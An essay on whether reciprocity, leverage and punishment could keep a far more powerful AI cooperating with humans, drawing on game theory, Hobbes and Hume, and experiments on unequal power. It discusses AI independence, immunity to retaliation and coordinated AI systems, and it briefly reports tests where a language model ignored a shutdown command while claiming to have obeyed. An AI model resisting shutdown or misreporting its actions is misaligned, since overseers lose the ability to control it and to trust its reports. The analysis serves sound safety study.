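# Whether reciprocity-based cooperation would survive an AI becoming far more powerful than humans

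## Reciprocity and what it needs to work

Reciprocity means answering help with help and harm with harm. Much human cooperation depends on it. Neighbors lend each other tools, firms pay their suppliers and governments keep trade agreements partly because each side expects the other to respond in kind. Both sides gain from the arrangement, both can retaliate if it goes wrong, and either can usually leave. But an artificial intelligence (AI) much more powerful than the people it deals with might gain little from them, have little to fear from them and lose little if they left.

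Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that people and AI systems will keep needing each other, and that this will keep the relationship good. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, collects several versions of this hope and argues that it fails as AI grows more capable. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, object to plans in which an AI serves human goals while humans give no weight to its goals. They argue that an AI that gets nothing in return has no robust reason to stay cooperative in the long run, and that people can no longer enforce the arrangement once the AI has surpassed human abilities.

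### Cooperating because it pays, and because one cares

David Hume (1740), in *Of the obligation of promises*, described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither has any kindness for the other, and whoever helped first could not count on the other's gratitude. So each works alone, and both lose their harvests. Hume thought only omnipotence could make such men kinder, but they can learn that a service today brings another in return. A farmer can then help his neighbor "without bearing him any real kindness", and the neighbor returns the help because he foresees the consequences of refusing. On Hume's account, promises serve this kind of exchange, and a man who makes one accepts that nobody will trust him again if he breaks it.

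Hume distinguished this kind of exchange from what people do for those they love, which they may do without expecting any advantage. Here, care means the weight a party gives to another's welfare for its own sake. (People also follow some rules because they value following them, even when nobody is watching.) Reciprocity and care can produce the same behavior for years, then lead to different behavior when circumstances change. A farmer who helps his neighbor only to get help with his own harvest has no reason to continue once he buys a combine harvester, but one who is fond of his neighbor may well carry on.

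Mohseni makes the same distinction for AI. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. Mohseni uses "exchange mutualism" for one that would leave both humans and the AI better off even if the AI cared nothing for humans.

### Direct reciprocity

Natural selection favors traits that help animals survive and breed, so biologists had to explain why an animal would reduce its own chances to help an unrelated one. Robert Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, answered that helping can benefit the helper if the favor is later returned and if the helper loses less than the receiver gains. He imagined a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody jumps in, and a rescuer who runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning with him. If the roles are later reversed and the rescued man returns the favor, each man has exchanged a one-in-two chance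 of death for about one in ten.

The man on the bank would do even better, however, if he accepted a rescue himself and later refused to attempt one. Helping therefore survives only among individuals who stop helping those who don't help them in return. This is called direct reciprocity, which means cooperating with a partner over repeated dealings on condition that the partner also cooperates. Trivers thought that long lives, stable groups and mutual dependence favored it, and that strong dominance hierarchies worked against it, because a subordinate animal can seldom do anything for a dominant one that the dominant one could not do for itself. Trivers was writing about animals more than fifty years ago, but the worry about AI is similar.

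### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect, which means taking advantage of a partner who cooperates. One player's payoffs look like this, and the other's are the mirror image:

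| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the two players meet only once, each scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both see this and defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

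Repetition can change the sum. Let δ be the probability that the players will meet for another round or, equivalently, the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. Suppose the partner follows the harshest available strategy, which game theorists call Grim: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever. Against Grim, a player who always cooperates earns

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

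A player who defects straight away takes T once and then P in every later round:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is what a player gains today by cheating, 5 − 3 = 2. The denominator is the difference between a successful cheat's payoff and the payoff of a player whom nobody trusts, 5 − 1 = 4. Cooperating therefore earns at least as much as cheating only if the weight on the future is at least 2/4, or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both earn 6. At 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and cheating earns 14, while at 0.4 cheating earns more.

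Grim never cooperates again after a partner defects. Axelrod and Hamilton were more interested in tit for tat, which had won Axelrod's computer tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Because tit for tat returns to cooperation one round after its partner does, the partner may try alternating between defecting and cooperating. Deterring this takes more patience than grim requires, with δ at least (T − R) / (R − S), or about 0.67 with these payoffs.

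*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on how people play these games in the laboratory, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. Participants played many games, and in the repeated ones a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. In their first game, 34% cooperated in the opening round when the payoffs and δ fell short of the threshold, against 51% when they met it. By the seventh game, the figures were 14% and 49%. So people learn fairly quickly to stop cooperating when they cannot gain from it, but about half still do not cooperate when they could gain.

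Part of the explanation is fear of being the only one who cooperates. The 0.5 threshold assumes the partner is certain to play Grim, but a real player can't be sure of that. If she thinks her partner is as likely to always defect as to play Grim, then by Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula, δ must be at least 0.6 for cooperation to be worth the risk with these payoffs. With a longer horizon, where δ is 0.9, about a 6% chance that her partner will play Grim is enough. In one experiment, the lone cooperator's loss was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation, and hardly anyone cooperated even though δ was 0.75 and the basic condition held.

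### What has to be in place

The inequality is short because the game already has several assumptions built into it. One is that the players keep meeting without knowing which meeting will be the last. If they knew, neither would have a reason to cooperate in the final round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Laboratory players do not reason all the way back, but Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a collapse of cooperation at the end as a hallmark of games with a known length.

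Players must also be able to recognize each other and find out what the other did. A trader who can cheat under one name and return under another avoids the future losses that would otherwise deter him.

Grim deters defection because each side's fallback, the payoff after cooperation breaks down, is only 1 per round instead of 3. If the fallback rises to 2.5, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. As the fallback approaches the reward from cooperation, the required δ approaches 1, which no relationship with any chance of ending can meet. Grim therefore works only if both sides have a poor fallback, and one side's fallback can improve without the other's improving.

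Finally, the partners must have something worth exchanging. R is larger than P only because each player contributes something the other would miss. If one partner contributes nothing, the other has no gains to protect by cooperating.

Axelrod and Hamilton's payoff table has the same numbers for both players. This symmetry resembles parity, a rough equality of power in which each side can seriously harm the other. People dealing with a much stronger AI could not count on parity.

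### Leverage, sanctions and partner choice

Outside the laboratory, people and animals keep their partners honest in several ways, and three terms cover most of them.

Leverage is the ability to withhold something the other side needs, or to do it enough harm to matter to it. For example, a thousand-dollar fine gives leverage over most households but not over a large bank. Mohseni therefore measures the damage humans could do to an AI as a fraction of what the AI could produce, so the same damage counts for less against a more productive system.

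A sanction is a loss that one party imposes on a partner who cheats or contributes too little. Tit for tat uses a mild one, withdrawing cooperation for a single round, and courts impose heavier ones. A developer who retires a misbehaving AI model also imposes a sanction.

Partner choice can sustain cooperation without punishment. A diner who has a bad meal goes to another restaurant next time, so restaurants that want to keep their customers cook well. Like sanctions, partner choice works only for those who have leverage, which here means that the diner has other restaurants to go to and the restaurant wants the diner's money.

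### Better off than what?

Whether a relationship is good for a party depends on what it is compared with, and two points of comparison are easily confused. The no-interaction baseline is how well the party would do if the other party did not exist. The disagreement point is how well it would do if bargaining between them broke down.

Suppose a shopkeeper makes a profit of $1,000 a week. A gang moves into the neighborhood and offers her protection for $300 a week. If she refuses, the gang will break her windows and frighten off her customers, and her profit will fall to $400. She agrees to pay, which leaves her with $700. The deal is peaceful, and both sides prefer it to a fight. Her decision depends only on how paying compares with refusing, and by that measure she gains $300 a week, even though she is $300 a week worse off than if the gang had never existed.

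Her no-interaction baseline is $1,000 and her disagreement point is $400. Mohseni's central observation is that bargaining protects only the $400. Humans could therefore reach a voluntary and stable agreement with an AI and still be worse off than before AI existed. The disagreement point can be low even without threats or violence. If talks failed and a very productive AI outbid people for land, energy and materials, people would end up with less than they had before, much as the shopkeeper would if a rich competitor bought every other building in the street and doubled the rents.

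### What "far more powerful" can mean

When people say that AI may become far more powerful than humans, they can mean any of three things, which would not all affect reciprocity in the same way.

"More powerful" may mean more capable, or better at tasks. An AI could be more capable than humans, and the two could still need each other a great deal. For example, a surgeon is better at surgery than anyone else in the operating room but still cannot start without the anesthetist.

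They may mean independence, which in Mohseni's model is the share of its full output that an AI could still produce without human cooperation. It ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing alone, to 1, where it loses nothing when people stop working with it.

"More powerful" may also mean immune to retaliation, so that humans can no longer impose a loss the AI would notice. This is separate from independence. A self-sufficient country may still fear a neighbor's missiles, and a landowner with armed guards may not fear his laborers but still need them at harvest. Mohseni expects greater capability to bring both more independence and more immunity, but he presents this as an assumption, not a result of the model.

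Mossakowski and Grass note that the median forecast for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches nearly all human experts across a wide range of non-physical tasks, moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The evidence on retaliation is less settled but worrying. They cite tests in which a language model could ignore a command to shut down and still claim to have obeyed it. If people cannot rely on a system to stop when told, they cannot count on punishing it by switching it off.

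AI's independence from humans is further away. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped Mohseni with the mathematical analysis and drafting of his paper, but he directed the work and reviewed the proofs himself. Humans also still build and run the chip factories, data centers and power stations that AI depends on. According to Mohseni, two developments would end this dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. He also says it may never end if new tasks for people keep appearing.

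## Whether equal strength is the basis of mutual restraint: Hobbes, Hume and their critics

One old explanation for why people leave each other's lives and property alone is that they are roughly equal in strength. If this is right, people who have to live beside a much stronger AI have reason to worry. The idea comes mainly from Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, who meant somewhat different things by it.

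### Hobbes: nobody is strong enough to be safe

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes grants that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but he argues that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger.

On Hobbes's account, this equality leads to war before it leads to restraint. People of equal ability have equal hopes, so two who want the same thing become enemies. Each distrusts the other, and the safest course for each is to strike first and master as many people as he can, until nobody is left who could endanger him. But Hobbes explains in his earlier book *De Cive* that a war among equals cannot end in victory, because every conqueror is still exposed to the next attacker. He says it would be a miracle if even the strongest died of old age. Fear of death therefore gives everyone a reason to accept peace, on terms that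 require each to give up the same liberties as the rest.

The argument depends on nobody being able to win, and Hobbes considers what would happen if somebody could. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he writes that all men at first had a right to rule the rest, and gave it up only because they could not enforce it. A man with irresistible power would have had no reason to give up that right, and could have ruled everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes is explaining God's authority here, which he derives from omnipotence rather than from any agreement. In *De Cive* he applies the same reasoning to human conquerors, and adds that it would be absurd to free a weak captive and so make him a strong enemy.

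Hobbes's argument depends on even the strongest person being vulnerable to being killed by others, and a powerful AI might not be vulnerable in the same way. It wouldn't need to sleep, and it could run as many copies in different buildings, whereas a person has only one body. People could still combine against it, and Hobbes counted alliances among the ways the weak can overcome the strong. So his argument for restraint would fail only if the AI could withstand all people acting together.

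### Hume: creatures who cannot make their resentment felt

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines people living among rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they can never resist. He thinks people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures would have no property, would keep their possessions only by permission, and would have only their masters' compassion to protect them.

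Hume uses "justice" to mean mainly the rules of property and promises, and he thinks these rules bind people only where they are useful. He tests this by imagining different circumstances. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property, just as nobody now needs to own the air. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will save them, whoever owned it before. If everyone loved his neighbor as himself, fences and contracts would be pointless. The weak creatures are another such case, because their masters suffer no inconvenience from taking what they want, so rules against taking it would be useless.

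A rule of property would, however, be very useful to the creatures. Hume bases justice on public utility but doesn't count the creatures as part of the public. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that they are rational enough to obey, to hand over their possessions and to resent their position. But they have no part in making the conventions and get no benefit from them.

Hume thought men's treatment of animals was plainly a case of this kind. He was less comfortable applying the idea to people. Europeans, he wrote, had been "tempted" to imagine themselves equally far above the American Indians, and had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". So the gentle treatment that was supposed to protect the weak had failed in the one human case where Hume thought the strong had seen themselves as that far superior. Men acting together also had the bodily strength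 to keep women down, but Hume thought women could usually break up the alliance through social skill and charm. His view of women is condescending, but it allows that people who would lose any fight can have another kind of leverage.

A few lines later, Hume imagines people who could each survive and reproduce entirely alone. They would have no use for one another and no reason to restrain themselves, so they would be incapable of justice. Independence rules out justice in this case, whereas in the case of the weak creatures it was the stronger party's immunity to retaliation. An AI that was both independent of humans and immune to their retaliation would fall outside Hume's justice for both reasons.

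### Hart and Gauthier

Twentieth-century writers restated the idea without the state of nature. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart listed some plain facts about human beings that give any society a reason to have certain rules. One is "approximate equality", meaning that no individual is so much stronger than others that he could subdue them for long without help. Mutual forbearance therefore makes sense for everyone. Another is that people are easy to hurt. Hart noted that if people became almost immune to attack by one another, as some animals with shells are, one obvious reason for a rule against killing would disappear. He stressed that these facts could have been different and might one day change.

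Hart also said that most people care about others to a limited extent. David Gauthier tried to do without that assumption in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that a rational person has reason to accept moral limits if everyone who accepts them benefits. Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, quotes him as saying that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Gauthier also accepted that, between unequals, the stronger party may do best by coercing the weaker, and that his theory would then give the stronger party no reason to stop.

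### Cause, origin and obligation

These writers make it easy to confuse three claims about rough equality of strength. The causal claim is that people restrain themselves because they are roughly equal, and would stop if they no longer were. The historical claim is that rough equality explains how rules of justice arose. The moral claim is that rough equality makes those rules binding, so that without it the strong do the weak no injustice by ignoring the rules.

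The historical claim is the weakest. Hobbes conceded that a war of every man against every man had probably never existed all over the world at once. Hume doubted that it could ever have lasted, since people grow up in families that teach them some rules. In his account, rules begin in the family and spread mainly through contact and mutual need, as families and then whole societies find it useful to deal with one another.

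Even if the causal and historical claims were both true, the moral claim would not follow. Suppose landlords began fitting smoke alarms only because inspectors fined those who didn't, and many would stop if the city fired its inspectors. The fines would explain why the practice began and why it continues, but they would not show that a landlord may stop fitting alarms once nobody can fine him, because the danger to tenants is also a reason to fit them.

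The moral claim depends on a further premise, that a rule binds someone only if keeping it serves his own ends. Gauthier argued for something close to this, and Hobbes often writes as if he believed it. Most of the dispute is about this premise. Hume, at least in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, does not need it. On Sugden's reading, Hume argues that people began to follow rules of justice out of self-interest but came to feel obliged by them through sympathy: a bystander who sees one person cheat another shares the victim's distress and disapproves, even if he has nothing to lose himself.

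Even if we reject the moral claim and hold that a powerful AI would wrong people by taking their land, the AI might still take it. The causal claim therefore matters more for predicting what such an AI would do.

Hobbes offers the strong some reasons for restraint. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he answers a character he calls the Foole, who sees nothing unreasonable in breaking an agreement when it pays, above all when the prize is enough power to ignore everyone else. Hobbes replies that nobody can defend himself alone. A man who openly breaks his agreements will find allies only if they misjudge him, and he cannot count on that. Hobbes reasons similarly for his rule that everyone should acknowledge others as equals. Even if nature has made people unequal, he says, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms.

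Both arguments assume that the strong party needs other people's help, or at least their agreement to peace. The reply to the Foole also assumes that others will learn of a betrayal. In *Covenants and reputations*, Peter Vanderschraaf simulated a community whose members could learn of past betrayals only through private communication, and found that the threat to their reputations did not effectively deter cheating. Hobbes's reply might not apply to a much stronger AI, either because it would not need human allies or because it could hide what it had done.

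### The objection from vulnerability

If justice is a set of rules that people follow for mutual advantage, as Gauthier holds, then those with nothing to contribute have no claim under it. Many philosophers think a theory with this consequence cannot be a theory of justice at all. Critics call this the vulnerability objection.

In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan contrasted "justice as reciprocity" with "subject-centered justice". On a reciprocity view, a person has rights because she can contribute to others' gains or threaten them. On a subject-centered view, she has rights because of her own characteristics, such as having needs or being able to suffer. Buchanan also objected, in a passage David Schmidtz (2012) quotes in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, that reciprocity gives no way to judge the choice that determines who counts as a contributor. Whether someone can contribute depends partly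 on how others have arranged things. A person who cannot walk is at much less of a disadvantage in a town with ramps than in one full of stairs. Similarly, if AI systems came to design most workplaces for themselves, with no doors or lighting and with contracts that close in milliseconds, people who could have contributed in a different economy would be unable to.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argued that social contract theories go wrong by failing to separate the question of who makes the rules from the question of whom the rules are for. The parties to the imagined contract are rough equals who expect to gain from it, and they choose rules for people like themselves. This postpones or leaves out justice for people with serious disabilities, people in much poorer countries and animals. Nussbaum would start from what each creature needs for a decent life, whatever it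 can offer in return.

There are several replies. John Rawls, the best-known modern contract theorist, said that he was setting severe disability aside and that an account of justice need not cover every case of right and wrong. Schmidtz holds that reciprocity is at the core of a just society but that any single principle is only one element of justice. Sugden thinks the objection misreads Hume, for whom duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice. A father's duty to look after his children does not depend on what they will give him in return, and the law required English parishes in Hume's day to support the destitute.

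Sugden's reply seems right about Hume, but if only humane feeling protects the weak, their safety depends on whether the strong have it. Hume assumed that people are naturally sympathetic, which nobody can take for granted about an AI.

### Vanderschraaf's model

Vanderschraaf tried to answer the objection while still assuming that agents care only about themselves, in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) and later in his book *Strategic Justice*. Lina Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable* (2022) describes the book's model as follows.

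People meet in pairs, with new partners each round and no known last round. Roles are random in each round. A provider produces a good. An active recipient can refuse the provider's offer, which destroys the good for both, so she has some leverage. An inactive person has to take whatever the provider chooses to give.

The rule is that a provider gives half to any innocent partner, active or not. A provider who gives an innocent partner less becomes guilty. Others then give him nothing when he is a recipient and refuse his offers when he is a provider. So a selfish provider who would like to keep everything still shares with a helpless partner, because if he cheated her, everyone else would stop cooperating with him without her having to retaliate.

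For this to be worthwhile, the others must be able to tell the guilty from the innocent, and the providers must expect to be helpless often enough themselves. Vanderschraaf considers someone whose partners are always inactive when she is the provider, so she gives a lot away. She still gains from the sharing rule, which insures her against her own inactive rounds, if she is inactive more than 29.29% of the time. One simple way to get this figure is to assume that each extra bit of the good is worth less than the last, so that a share x has the value √x. If everyone shares, she gets half in every round, which is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. If nobody shares with inactive people, she gets 1 in each round when she is active and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1 − q, where q is the fraction of rounds in which she is inactive. Sharing is better for her when 0.71 is more than 1 − q, so q must be above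 about 0.29.

Eriksson's objection concerns people who are always helpless. The insurance argument shows that providers do better by sharing with all inactive people than by sharing with none. But they might do at least as well by excluding those who will never be providers, who are usually easy to identify.

A simpler game of Sugden's, based on the collections that British workers once took up for sick colleagues, can be used to quantify this. Suppose a group has ten members, one of whom can never contribute, and each week one member at random falls sick. Each contribution takes 1 unit of well-being from the giver and gives the sick member 3. If the group supports everyone, each contributor gains 1.5 units a week on average: 2.4 from the chance of being sick and receiving eight contributions, less 0.9 for the weeks in which she contributes. If the group leaves out the member who cannot contribute,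 she contributes less often and gains 1.6. With no collection she gains nothing, so supporting everyone is far better for her than having no collection, and slightly worse than leaving that member out. If six of the ten could never contribute, the other four would only break even by including them.

Vanderschraaf could answer that he needed to show only that self-interested people *can* keep up a rule that protects the vulnerable, and the model does show that. But Eriksson points out that suitable punishments can make almost any behavior stable. She asks why self-interested people would set up punishments that burden them and protect people who bring them no benefit. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* likewise accepts that such a system can protect the vulnerable, but not that it is guaranteed to.

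Sugden's explanation of how the helpless might come to be included relies on ordinary human feeling, which Vanderschraaf's agents lack. Once a group has the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute, it is a small step to say that everyone should contribute *if they can*, and excluding a colleague who can't would seem cruel.

The model offers limited hope to people facing a much stronger AI. If several powerful AI systems punished any among them that mistreated humans, each might treat humans well out of self-interest. The rule might even outlast the reasons for adopting it, if no system could safely be the first to break it. But the systems would have to keep punishing mistreatment of a group that was easy to identify and contributed little. They would also lack the insurance motive unless they expected to become helpless themselves, perhaps because newer systems might overtake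 them. Systems that coordinate well could also agree to drop the rule together.

### Do equals fight less?

Statistical studies of war have mostly found that states of similar strength fight each other more than unequal ones do, the opposite of what one might expect if equality made the strong hold back. *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), by the political scientist Stuart Bremer, compared every pair of states in each year from 1816 to 1965, about 200,000 cases. War was less likely to break out when one state was overwhelmingly stronger than the other, even after he allowed for other differences between the pairs. Sharing a border, having no alliance, and lacking an advanced economy or a democratic government all had larger effects. Erich Weede had found the same pattern in 1976 among neighboring states in Asia between 1950 and 1969, counting a ten-to-one advantage in power as overwhelming.

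Hobbes thought equality was what made war endless, but he did not expect inequality to make people safe either. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he warns that in small groups a few extra men on one side can be enough to ensure victory, and so encourage an invasion.

Wars between unequal states can be rare without the stronger state showing restraint, because a state that is sure to lose will often give in before the fighting starts. In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. All three let its troops in without a war, and within weeks they had lost their independence. A count of that year's wars therefore includes none between these countries and the Soviet Union. Hobbes even thought that a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace out of fear is bound to keep it.

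Bremer counted only wars between recognized states, so the statistics also leave out many of the most unequal conflicts, such as colonial conquests of peoples the European powers did not recognize as states. And a ten-to-one advantage may be small compared with the gap that could open between humans and AI.

So these studies give little support to the idea that parity prevents violence, but they do not show that stronger sides restrain themselves. They measure how often two sides fight, while restraint means that the stronger side takes less than it could. If a shopkeeper pays a gang $300 a week not to break her windows, an observer who counts only broken windows will think the gang is leaving her alone. Peace between people and a dominant AI could also depend on people giving in to its demands. To find out, one would have to look at how much people still had and whether they could refuse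 a demand without losing it.

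## What can restrain a much stronger party: punishment, exit and long-term interest

A party that would win any fight may still hold back if it would lose something by fighting. The weaker party may be able to punish it or leave, or the stronger party may want what the weaker one will produce later. How well these restraints work depends on how much the stronger party would lose, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma offers a simple way to calculate that.

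### The repeated game between unequals

With T = 5 and R = 3, cooperating is worthwhile if the weight on the future, δ, is at least (T − R) / (T − P), which is 0.5 when the fallback payoff P is 1. If only one player becomes better at managing alone, its P rises while the other player's stays at 1.

| Strong player's fallback | δ it needs | Rounds the relationship must last, on average |
|---|---|---|
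| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | no number is enough |

Suppose the strong player's fallback is 2.9 and δ is 0.9. The strong player earns 30 by cooperating and 31.1 by cheating, so it cheats. The weak player, whose fallback is still 1, would keep cooperating, but cooperation needs both of them. Once the strong player's fallback reaches 3, it cheats however patient it is.

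Greater strength alone does not rule out cooperation. If the strong player can seize 100 points from a trusting partner instead of 5, but its fallback stays at 1, the required δ rises to 0.98. That is demanding, but a patient enough player still cooperates. Similarly, an army that could burn every farm in a valley has reason to spare them while it depends on them for food, and much less reason once it can get food elsewhere.

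The gap between cooperation and collapse can also close because the weak player's help becomes less valuable. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, modeled pairs in which each player can pay a cost c to help the other. The strong player's help is worth (1 + α)b and the weak player's only (1 − α)b, where α measures the inequality between them. Cooperation is then stable only if the chance w of meeting again satisfies

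w > c / ((1 − α)b).

If a player gives up 0.4 to help and b is 1, cooperation between equals requires a 40% chance of meeting again. At α = 0.5 it requires an 80% chance, and from α = 0.6 upward even certainty is not enough, because the strong player gives up at least as much by cooperating as it gets back.

Colnaghi and colleagues also studied the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. When partners were fairly unlikely to meet again, the most successful strategy in their simulations was to cooperate with equals and stronger partners and exploit weaker ones.

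### Experiments with unequal resources

People do not always play as the formulas predict. To test how they play when one partner has more than the other, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds. In each round, both players received tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by that player's productivity and split the pot equally.

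For two players, with tokens e and productivities r, player 1 has a reason to contribute everything only if

δ × r₂e₂ / 2 ≥ (1 − r₁/2) × e₁.

The right side is what player 1 saves by keeping her tokens this round. The left side is what she loses if her partner stops contributing next round, weighted by δ. Suppose both have a productivity of 1.6, so each token a player contributes returns 0.8 to her. A player with 75 of the 100 tokens saves 15 by keeping them and later loses 20 a round, so she needs a δ of 0.75. With 80 tokens she saves 16 and loses 16, so she needs a δ of 1. With more than 80, her partner's threat to stop contributing can never be enough to keep her contributing.

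| Tokens per round | Productivity | Share of tokens people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 72.2% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 49.0% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 72.8% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 (richer player more productive) | 73.5% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 (richer player less productive) | 45.5% |

Cooperation was lowest when the richer player was also the less productive one. By the formula, such a player saves 26.25 tokens by contributing nothing and loses only 23.75 a round if her partner stops contributing, so no δ is high enough to make contributing worthwhile for her. In practice, the richer players contributed 39.7% of their tokens and their poorer partners 62.9%. The richer players ended up with 79.5 tokens a round and the poorer ones with 43.5.

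Pairs in which the richer player was also more productive did as well as pairs of equals. But these richer players got back 95% of every token they contributed to the pot, so they lost only 5% of what they gave. A powerful AI would presumably also be richer and more productive than humans, but it would not normally get back most of the food or land it gave them. Even with these productivities, the formula rules out full cooperation once the richer player has more than about 93% of the tokens.

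Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the experiment in person with 550 people and found much the same pattern. They also tried a version with 554 people in which both players received a fixed reward only if their joint contributions reached a threshold. Here unequal tokens lowered total payoffs even when the richer player was more productive. Wang and colleagues think the players disagreed about what was fair, since a rich player may want both to give the same amount while a poor one may want both to give the same proportion of their tokens.

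### Unequal power to punish

In these games the only way to punish a partner was to stop contributing. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had 120 people play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas in pairs and let them fine each other directly after each round. Fining always cost the punisher one unit. A "strong" player's fine took four units from the partner, while a "weak" player's took one. Either player could also sit out a round.

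A player who cheated a cooperative partner earned 3 units instead of 1. The fine a weak player could impose was smaller than this gain, while a strong player's was twice the gain. Strong players punished more often, but this didn't make weak players cooperate more. When a weak player cheated a cooperative partner, he cooperated in the next round 35% of the time if the partner had punished him and 43% if not, a difference too small to mean much. Between two strong players, punishing a cheat reduced his cooperation in the next round from 71% to 22%. Cheats did respond to the partner's own behavior. They switched to cooperating 48% of the time after the partner had cooperated and 10% of the time after the partner had cheated too.

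Weak players retaliated against strong partners in about a fifth of the cases where they could, and nobody retaliated against a weak partner. Bone and colleagues suggest that people resented the strong players' fines because they saw them as an attempt to get ahead. But both kinds of player cooperated more when their partner was strong, so the ability to punish may have had some effect even though punishing did not help.

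One possible explanation was that players could only cooperate fully or not at all. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) therefore let 120 players choose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds, and raised the strong player's fine to six units. Punishment from strong players still did not increase cooperation.

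All these players could answer a fine with a fine of their own or sit out a round. When only one side can punish, the weaker side complies more. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an earlier experiment in which one player in each pair could demand money from the other and then punish a refusal. Most of the weaker players paid, and the stronger ones punished more often and more severely as they gained experience.

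The evolutionary model in *Hypocrisy and Corruption* has a similar result. When some individuals can punish others much more easily than others can punish them, a selfish, powerful minority can keep everyone else behaving altruistically. There is plenty of cooperation in such a group, but the weak do nearly all of it.

### When only one side can leave

Exit is also worth much more to a party that has alternatives. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one student in each group played a prisoner's dilemma with two others at the same time for 60 rounds, with payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. In 29 of the groups, this central player could replace one partner every ten rounds with a student who was waiting and earning nothing. In the other 17 groups, nobody could replace anyone.

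Partners cooperated more because the central player could replace them, but many central players did not cooperate as much in return. Hilbe and colleagues counted a central player as an extortioner if she cooperated clearly less than her partners but still made cooperation worthwhile for them. Of the 29 central players who could replace partners, 13 were extortioners, compared with one of the 17 who could not. The 13 earned 27.1 cents per game and their partners earned 16.1. In groups where the central player could replace partners but did not extort them, both sides earned 22.1 cents.

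In an ordinary repeated game, people resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found that players facing an extortioner refused to cooperate fully, even though this reduced their own earnings, so extortion earned less than generosity. In the later experiment, the few who resisted usually lost their place.

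Sixteen central players, a slight majority, could have exploited their partners but didn't, and the payoffs alone do not explain their restraint. They were students playing with other students for small sums, and may have thought exploiting them was unfair.

### Coalitions of the weak

Weak individuals can sometimes match a stronger one by acting together. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied small egalitarian societies, such as bands of nomadic hunter-gatherers, and argued that their members still had the urge to dominate. When a man started to bully the others, they ridiculed him and ignored his orders, and if he persisted they might drive him out or kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group dominates anyone who tries to dominate it.

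Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari, recorded an extreme case. A man named /Twi had killed three people, and the others ambushed him. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died both men and women stabbed his body with spears. Because they shared the act, no single killer could be targeted for revenge.

Bone and colleagues suggest that joint punishment might succeed where their individual players failed, since the target is less able to retaliate against a group and more likely to accept its judgment. Under the rules of their game, one weak player could not make cheating unprofitable, but four weak players could together impose the same fine as a strong one if each spent one unit.

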